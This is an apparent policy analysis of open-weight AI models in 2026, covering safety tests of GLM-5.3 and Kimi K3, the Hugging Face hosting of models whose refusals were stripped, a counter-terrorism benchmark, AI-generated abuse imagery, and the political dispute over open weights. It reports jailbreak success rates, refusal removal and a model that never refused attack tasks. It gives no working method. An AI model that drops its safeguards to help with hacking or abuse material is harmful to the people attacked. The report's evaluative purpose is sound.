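The timing of the tests matters as much as the results. The Kimi K3 results appeared while Moonshot could still have held back the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights, and the Japanese institute's came out two months after them. Those results could help defenders prepare, but they could no longer affect Z.ai's decision to release the model. A two-week delay would have been more useful if government testers had used it to finish their work and publish the results.

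### How the safeguards performed

The harshest findings came from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious hackers, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

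Even at the low end of that range, the safeguards offer little protection. If each attempt independently has a 64% chance of success, an attacker who tries three times will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access around Mythos. Anthropic also chose the techniques, and simple ones would probably not still work against guardrails it had spent months improving. The comparison is also uneven because safeguarded Claude models have classifiers as well as trained refusals, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its refusals. It is the right comparison for predicting which model a criminal would prefer, but it is less useful for judging whether Z.ai trained its model carelessly.

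However, Irregular found the same weakness when it tested the officially published weights. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the 13 attack scenarios. Whatever functions Z.ai had reserved for verified users, the public version could still break into a simulated network and extract data from it.

CAISI had seen a similar pattern in GLM-5.2 in July. The model refused most of the 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks it had tried. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build the attack. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so these results reflect only the safeguards in the weights.

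GLM-5.2 therefore had working refusals, but they did not cover the most dangerous work. This may have been partly deliberate, because authorised testers also build exploits, and a model that always refused would be useless to the small security teams that Z.ai says it wants to help. But Z.ai had said that GLM-5.3's safeguards could distinguish legitimate work from attacks, and none of these tests shows the published weights doing so.

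Better refusals would have deterred some casual misuse, but not an attacker prepared to remove them. The two weeks Z.ai spent strengthening its safeguards could have made a lasting difference mainly on its own service.

That service's low price could still attract misuse. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, less than a sixth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. No published test measured how well Z.ai screens requests or bans accounts there.

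Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Irregular's findings. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing, and that he expected its leading labs to take corrective measures.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

By October 6, more than five weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco credits this observation to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert considers it evidence against calls to ban open models.

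The observation counts against the most alarming predictions. If the model had let unskilled criminals shut down hospitals or power grids within weeks, people would have noticed the damage even without knowing which model was involved. The observation is much weaker evidence that the model has done no harm, because nobody monitors a copy on a criminal's own server and victims usually can't see what tools an attacker used.

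A month without publicly reported misuse establishes little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a one in ten chance of publicly identifying the model each time. There would be a 35% chance that none of the ten had been publicly linked to the model.

Some attacks that people might associate with GLM-5.3 happened before its open release. In the week the model was announced, the security firm Dream reported that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The open release came two weeks later. Open-source agents are also programs that direct a model, which may be open or closed. Concern about cheap hacking tools predates GLM-5.3 too. Security researchers raised it about GLM-5.2 in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*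 (2026).

In November, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

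The increase began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but "cheap open models" describes GLM-5.2 and several rivals as well as it does GLM-5.3. Attackers' software was improving at the same time. Resold access is a separate problem that usually involves models on a provider's servers. The finding is good evidence that criminals were using open-weight models in the autumn, but it does not show how many of the attacks depended on GLM-5.3.

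Investigators could learn more from the hijacked cloud systems that the Japanese institute mentioned. An attacker who runs a model on someone else's server has to put several hundred gigabytes of weights there. If the files are still there when the owner finds the intrusion, investigators can identify the exact model from them.

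## Modified models on Hugging Face: what hosts and licences can control after release

Refusal training takes few resources to undo, and people have already uploaded copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. These copies, called modified models, are easy to find on Hugging Face, so someone who wants one doesn't have to make it.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) puts the site's total at over 2.9 million models, so the tagged ones made up roughly one in 450. The count is only a loose guide to the danger. It misses modified models without the tags, and it probably includes many weak models and several versions of the same one. A modified copy of a small, old model is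 little use to a hacker, but many hackers could use a single good modified copy of GLM-5.3.

### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed for any of this. Hugging Face therefore has to distinguish models that will answer anything from models built for crime.

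The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate either. This rule depends on what a model could do, regardless of its maker's intent. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, so Hugging Face could arguably use the rule against many of the 6,500.

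In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other modified models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that reportedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. So did other people's models that were openly advertised for attacks, including one whose makers claimed it had written working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

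If the decision was based on the name, the rule is very weak, because an uploader can comply by writing a blander description. Hugging Face could instead restrict modified copies of any model whose hacking or biology capabilities exceed a set level. That would leave most of the 6,500 modified copies alone and focus the site's effort on the few base models above that level.

### The arguments for and against hosting them

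The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model "into an answering machine". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the developer also said most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because download counts don't show who downloaded a model or why.

At least some of the demand for unrestricted models is legitimate. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would not refuse them when they investigated the July breach. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is worried about the site's policy but agreed that such models help professionals investigate software flaws. Safety researchers also use them to measure what a model will do once it no longer refuses requests.

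Woodward objects that a popular site offering ready-made copies increases the scale of the problem, because it supplies people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves as well as determined criminals who could. He called such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". 何 reported that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the potential benefits did not outweigh the risks.

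Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose work helped explain how models refuse, said he felt torn. He wanted researchers to look for a way to let users customise a model without removing almost all of its restrictions. That would suit most legitimate users, such as a security team that needs a model to explain malware but not to help plan a bombing.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, measured the effect of removing a model's refusals. In July 2026 it reported pilot results from its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Four were closed and 23 open-weight, including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Two of the models were modified versions that anyone could download from mainstream sites, and the testers compared them with the standard versions.

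The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in the organisation's catalogue. The testers asked each question once, in text, without a jailbreak or a follow-up. They worded requests in three ways: with a stated intention to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Answers that warned of the danger and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
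| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two modified models | 89% and 100% |

The testers also checked whether the answers added anything to a web search. They had an AI agent run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded the difference. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the search found. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning with AI agents.

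Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had the safest results, and China's MiniMax was close behind. An open-weight developer can therefore train a model to refuse about as well as a closed one, at least when nobody is trying to bypass the training. The pilot included only four closed models, so it provides little evidence about which group is safer on average.

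The effect of claiming to be a researcher seems to conflict with the study by Campbell and colleagues, in which models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. But the comparisons differ, because the 42% is high relative to users who said they wanted to cause harm, and almost any other stated purpose would look better.

Including the two modified models lowered the overall refusal rate slightly. If every model got the same number of questions, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of them. The figures for the modified models measure willingness to answer more than skill. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and a willing answer may be wrong. Even so, the original developer's work on refusals had almost no effect on what these two copies would answer.

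### Image models

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It rated 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark web forum where analysts found 202 custom models in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. These models are often small add-on files that work offline, so they are easy to share and very hard to remove.

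The trend is less clear when still images are counted as well as videos. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports that the IWF's total for both rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029. The number of still images must therefore have fallen by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the number of still images then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

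IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. This wider availability is a plausible cause of the increase, but the totals include material from any kind of model, so they don't show how much came from open-weight models.

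Adults are victims too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, fake images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, mostly from the site Civitai.

Hugging Face's "Spaces" let people run a model in a web browser without downloading it, often on the company's own computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the research group AI Forensics, tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a clothed person. Seven produced an undressed version in response to one simple request. They also used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that generate images or video. Only 3% checked the results for explicit content, and none checked the requests.

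To see what people wanted from such tools, the researchers put up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. Although nobody had advertised the Spaces for sexual use, 73% of the 1,081 requests collected in a week were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise a person in a photograph, nearly always a woman, and 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor.

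Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for this reason, but it could also be too high. People whom other services have refused are more likely to try an unknown editor than people who want to remove a background, which any commercial editor can do.

Closed providers have had the same problem. Months after xAI promised to stop Grok from making such images, its website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The deepfakes disappeared soon after reporters asked about them.

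### Takedowns

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account that uploaded it. This stops people who would only use what they can find on a well-known site, probably including many teenagers who want to make fake nude images of a classmate. Anyone who already has a copy, knows of another site or can modify a model themselves is unaffected.

A model removed from one site can quickly return on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A site that removes such models should give no notice and should tell other sites what it has found.

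Some violations are much easier to spot than a text model's hidden purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornography of female celebrities, with explicit file names. The site's policy clearly bans such models, so the ambiguity over unrestricted text models can't explain why it hosted them.

Hugging Face relies partly on users to report violations. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. That is reasonable for a dispute over a mislabelled dataset, but it could discourage someone from reporting a model made in their likeness and draw others' attention to the model.

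### Gated downloads

A gate makes people log in and accept conditions before they can download a model. Some model owners also ask for a name and employer, or approve each request by hand. Gates deter casual or nervous users and leave a record that could help investigators, but a patient criminal can give false details.

A gate also limits access only if the model's owner turns people away. The modified GLM-5.3 that reportedly refuses 7.5% of harmful requests is gated, but its owner has no obvious reason to reject anyone. Even if a developer screens applicants carefully, a single approved user can spread the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had leaked them online.

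A gate run by Hugging Face itself would be more useful for the strongest modified models. Researchers and security teams could still download these models after a check. People who wanted to misuse them would have to look for another source, and some would find one.

### Licences and criminal law

A licence sets the legal terms for using a model. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face has promoted responsible AI licences, which forbid certain harmful uses. Such terms influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but criminals ignore them, and a developer cannot detect a breach on a private computer.

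A developer whose licence bans copies without safeguards could still ask Hugging Face to remove them, because the site accepts complaints that an upload infringes intellectual property. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, but a site might comply anyway to avoid a dispute. Z.ai has largely given up this option, since its permissive licences allow altered copies.

Criminal law reaches further than a licence because it can apply to anyone who has a copy. Britain prohibits adapting models to generate child sexual abuse material or distributing such models, with prison sentences of up to five years, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). As of March 2026, no US federal law explicitly criminalised these generators, and the European Union was still negotiating its own ban. The police also have to find the files,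 which is difficult when people use them offline. Such laws work better against models with no legitimate use than against general-purpose text models without refusals, which have many legitimate uses.

### Companies that run models for customers

The strongest open models need expensive hardware, so most people who want to use a modified copy have to rent computing power. A host that sells a model's answers can refuse to serve modified copies and can screen its customers' requests. A company that rents out bare machines sees little more than the customer's account and payments, but it can check who is renting a large cluster.

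Strict hosts stop people who lack the money or skill to run a model themselves, but not attackers who own the hardware, hijack someone else's or find a host that doesn't check what its users do. Hosts have almost no control over how people use small image models, because these run on an ordinary computer.

Hugging Face hosts Spaces itself, so it has much more control over them than over downloads. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how it screened these tools. She noted that it had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but had said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator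 Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

The company's explanation is partly convincing. Spaces run code that many people wrote, so no single filter would work on all 1.5 million. But Hugging Face could require image-editing Spaces to include a checker before it lists them in search results or gives them free computing power. It could start with the few hundred most popular.

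In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, subject to formal adoption by the member states.

### Optional filter models

Developers can also publish classifiers for other people to run alongside an open-weight model. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, sorts requests and answers into categories of harm that it learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy as input and checks content against it. A company can change its rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier, but checking content this way is slower and uses more computing power.

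An honest business that builds a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model can use one of these filters to stop customers from misusing it, since the customers never have the weights. A host can do the same for thousands of customers at once. But Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter off.

Many people who could use a filter don't. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a checker that blocks explicit pictures. The few Spaces that screened their results typically used it, and the rest could have added it for free.

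## The 2026 dispute over the reputation of open-weight models

The argument over whether open-weight models deserve trust intensified in July 2026 because of a new model rather than an attack. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, eleven days before it planned to publish the weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model rattled Silicon Valley because it was Chinese and came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

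Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, responded that open development was a risk that makes AI "ungovernable" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). He added that he might accept the marginal risk of publishing a model as good as Kimi K3, but was surprised that the Chinese government accepted it.

### Who said what

On July 24, a group of 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, Fortune (2026) reported. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

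Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models cost less for routine work and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. It concedes "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and altered copies are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It favours protections tied to demonstrated harms, but proposes none that would work on a downloaded copy.

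Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late, which left Anthropic as the only leading closed provider that hadn't signed. In a July 27 post for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence would take years. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

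OpenAI's position is less clear. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Forlini's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggests AI labs are struggling to control models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called that week for "democratizing" access to AI but did not oppose a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI then signed the letter.

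On August 17, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reported. He recommended that companies use AI to fix their defences quickly, and his main examples were OpenAI's products. His position is compatible with the letter, since someone can expect a release to help attackers and still think it should be legal.

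Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain from it:

| Party | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warns about powerful open models, but signed the letter | Sells closed models and has published gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban and wants mandatory testing | Has published no weights, and cheap open models compete with Claude |
| Nvidia | Opposes restrictions | Sells the chips that run open and closed models |
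| Hugging Face | Opposes restrictions | Needs developers to keep uploading models |
| Z.ai | Wants small teams to have advanced defensive tools | Uses open weights to win users abroad |
| Nathan Lambert | Opposes broad restrictions | Has built his career on open models |

In an interview that Uren quotes, Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, acknowledged that the company had to publish its weights for now if it wanted people to use its models. Nvidia's stake may have grown since July. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) linked to a September 4 podcast episode titled "Nvidia Buys Hugging Face". If that deal goes through, the leading seller of AI chips will own the main site for sharing open models.

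Security companies don't fit neatly on either side. They sell protection and so benefit from alarm about AI attacks, yet CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler signed the letter defending open weights. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, was alarmed by an open model but wanted to help defenders adopt AI faster, even if that sometimes gave attackers access to closed models too. The two camps disagree about what to do but mostly agree about the danger. In August more than 100 companies signed a further letter from OpenAI, which warned that AI could soon help attackers hit hospitals and water treatment plants. Anthropic and Hugging Face both signed it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

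### Whether anyone wants a ban

According to Uren, one unnamed source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August, found nobody who admitted to leading the campaign against open weights and said most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

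Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic would in effect ban everything that makes open models good. This is unfair to two of Amodei's proposals, controls on chips and on distillation, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not they published their weights. The criticism is stronger against mandatory testing, because a closed provider whose model fails can still release it behind guardrails, while an open-weight developer may have to keep its model private. Amodei says tests should decide whether open models pose more risk, but he also limits his praise to open models without dangerous capabilities, and the best open models were about to gain such capabilities.

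The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had protested the export order on its own models, partly on the grounds that other models could do the same things. In July the letter's signatories made a similar argument for open weights. But Anthropic's June argument was about a few simple flaws that even its small Haiku model could exploit, so it does not justify publishing a model that can do what others can't.

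Astral Codex Ten makes the best case for waiting rather than campaigning now for a ban on open models. It predicts that criminals will eventually use one to cause a serious but limited disaster and that governments will then panic and ban such models, so campaigning in advance would waste political effort. The weakness of this plan is that a later ban could stop new releases but could not recall the model that caused the disaster. The plan also relies on the first disaster being small, which is a reasonable assumption for hacking but less so for biology.

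### Misuse, China and copying

People often merge three complaints about open-weight models that need different evidence and different remedies.

The first worry is that criminals will misuse the models. Judging by tests of what models can do without their safeguards and investigations of real attacks, this worry is well founded for hacking, although the autumn's attacks can't be attributed to one model. The developer's nationality is irrelevant to this worry. Amodei pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

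Distrust of Chinese developers is a separate matter. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, and he considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be a secret one trained for the Chinese military. Intelligence on state programmes would provide evidence about this risk, while GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests provide little. Businesses have more ordinary reasons for distrust, such as where their data goes and whether a model has hidden flaws. Running the weights locally deals with the data concern but only partly with hidden flaws, because a buyer can test the model but usually can't see its training data.

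The third complaint is that Chinese companies copied American models through distillation. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform for large-scale distillation. In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web. Account records could support such charges. It is less certain how much the copying helped. Ball and Lambert both doubted that it explained Kimi K3's performance. In November, Reuters quoted a US official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

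Accusations of copying, even if true, concern how a company trained its model, not whether it released the weights. A Chinese developer could distil Claude and keep the resulting model closed, and an American developer could release the weights of a dangerous model without copying anyone. Advocates of open models told Axios they feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on models that other developers had built independently.

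### Lambert's changing view

Lambert objected to this kind of merging in April, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, he noted that people had also called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed. He thought critics were turning a specific worry about hacking into a case against open models in general.

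He also expected time and cost to provide some protection. He called the six to 18 months an open model takes to match a closed laboratory's abilities "a total blessing". He guessed that running a model as large as Mythos might take about 100 high-end processors, at around $10,000 a day. But he admitted that he didn't know how well defenders would use the delay, and that hacking might make it morally grey to release models above some level of skill.

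Both protections proved weaker than he hoped. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after the Mythos announcement, and it matched Mythos Preview on a test of how well models build attacks. GLM-5.3 also has less than a tenth as many weights as Lambert's example, so many more people can afford to run it.

In early October Lambert went further and wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but described this as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change.

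Besides the short wait, that comparison is flawed because large companies had already spent months fixing software with Mythos Preview and similar models by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, and might even show that withholding Mythos helped.

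A wave of serious software flaws then came to light, including PHP2Shell and one in the programming platform GitLab, and people began calling the month "Black October". By October 25 Lambert and his co-host were asking whether they had been wrong, according to the notes for the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). Five days later, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse.

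Lambert still had reason to doubt the worst forecasts. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. But a criminal would still have to get victims to the page, and Lambert argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, because defenders who find and report more flaws push the numbers up too. Lambert's April advice to keep fears about open models specific has held up better than his October verdict.

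### What governments did

The US government was stricter with a closed model than with open ones. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In August it showed companies a voluntary framework under which officials would review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework exempted open models in general, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework would not restrict open models already released.

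The second provision has a practical justification, because nobody can recall published weights. Exempting models before their release makes much less sense, since a review is most valuable when the developer can't fix a mistake afterwards. Reviewing models before release was also feasible, as CAISI and UK AISI had tested Kimi K3 in July before its weights came out.

Officials seem to have had doubts about the exemption from the start. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that at the August 4 meeting they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, relayed an August 12 WIRED report that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the frontier. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still had not published the framework by October 13, and it was unclear which models it covered.

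Congress could affect open weights less directly. After the Hugging Face breach, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. No developer can shut down a downloaded copy, so the bill's effect on open weights would depend largely on which systems it covered.

The government had not imposed the threatened sanctions by mid-October. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it might put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. A listing would not affect weights that people already have. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported on October 15 that the government had listed none of these companies over distillation. Zhou described a narrower response of procurement bans, support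 for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export controls on AI technology, including open-weight models. The government had promoted AI as a global public good, and open models helped Chinese companies win acceptance abroad, but Uren doubted that it would tolerate increasingly dangerous releases for long. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Uren suspected that the golden age of open releases was ending, but that had not happened by early December, when Amazon published Ergo.

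### Whether customers care

Misuse concerns have not visibly reduced adoption. The host Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, a month after the dispute began, and people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. In November, Maor (2026) wrote in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that lower costs, privacy and control were driving adoption, while many organisations were not dealing with the risks.

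These figures can't rule out that bad publicity slowed the adoption of open models. If open models' share of business use rose from 20% to 30% in a year, but would have reached 35% without the publicity (invented figures), the totals would still show only growth. The August figure also predates the release of GLM-5.3's weights and the autumn's attacks. A survey could measure the effect better by asking companies why they rejected open models, with misuse by strangers, distrust of China and the company's own security as separate answers.

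Procurement bans are a poor measure of this too. A ban on Chinese models would exclude even a carefully tested model from Z.ai but allow an American one with no safeguards, so it mainly reflects distrust of China.

Customers will probably react weakly. A bank that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers gets the savings and the privacy, and its use of the model does not make a criminal's copy any more dangerous to the bank. Uber, Spotify and Siemens all signed the July letter days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Signing does not prove that they use open models heavily, but they were evidently not embarrassed to defend such models.

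The damage is easier to see in politics and the press. On October 1, CBS News ran the headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a claim about open models in general. Developers of open models therefore have more to fear from new restrictions than from lost customers.

### A reputation that developers share

Restrictions on open models would fall on every developer that publishes weights, including those that tested carefully, so each has too little reason to be careful. Suppose ten developers publish models, and any one of them could spend an extra $5 million on safety testing (all figures are invented). The testing would make a disaster less likely and so save the ten companies $20 million in expected losses from new restrictions, or $2 million each. The group would gain $15 million overall, but the company that paid for the testing would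 lose $3 million. If lawmakers could tell careful developers from careless ones, so that a careless company bore half of the $20 million itself, spending $5 million on testing would save that company $10 million.

Developers that have held weights back provide a rough test of whether caution improves a developer's reputation. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks on safety grounds. Brockman issued his warning three days after Z.ai announced the delay, and he mentioned the coming release but not the precaution. The praise for the delay came from Concordia AI, which was close to Z.ai. The test is rough because GLM-5.3's safeguards turned out to be weak, so critics could fairly say that the delay had achieved little.

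OpenAI tested altered copies of gpt-oss before publishing the model and changed its methods when outside reviewers objected. Specialists gave it some credit, mostly with qualifications. A year later, the White House framework treated all open models alike, and the proposed sanctions singled out companies by nationality and alleged copying. Neither policy rewarded developers for running worst-case tests.

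Withholding a model can hurt a company's reputation, because if nothing bad happens, nobody can see the harm it prevented. Lambert used GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, as an example of a false alarm, and in 2026 Schneier dismissed the restricted release of Mythos Preview as publicity. Releasing a model's weights can hurt a developer's reputation too, because strangers can remove the model's refusals and upload the result under a name that includes the original. Modified copies of Z.ai's model have "GLM-5.3" in their titles, and careful work by Z.ai would not have prevented that.

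Less evidence supports the other half of the theory, that one careless release harms everyone. Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop simulated attacks, but the backlash had begun a week before those results came out and was largely about price and China. A shared reputation has also protected careless developers, since the August exemption applied to them too. A disaster that investigators traced to a particular open model would properly test the theory.

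The White House reportedly planned to extend the framework to frontier-level open models, which would distinguish models by how powerful they are but not by how careful their developers are. Officials could identify careful developers by offering a shorter review to any developer that gave government testers the weights early and published the results. In the example above, the shorter review would be enough if the faster release were worth more than $3 million.
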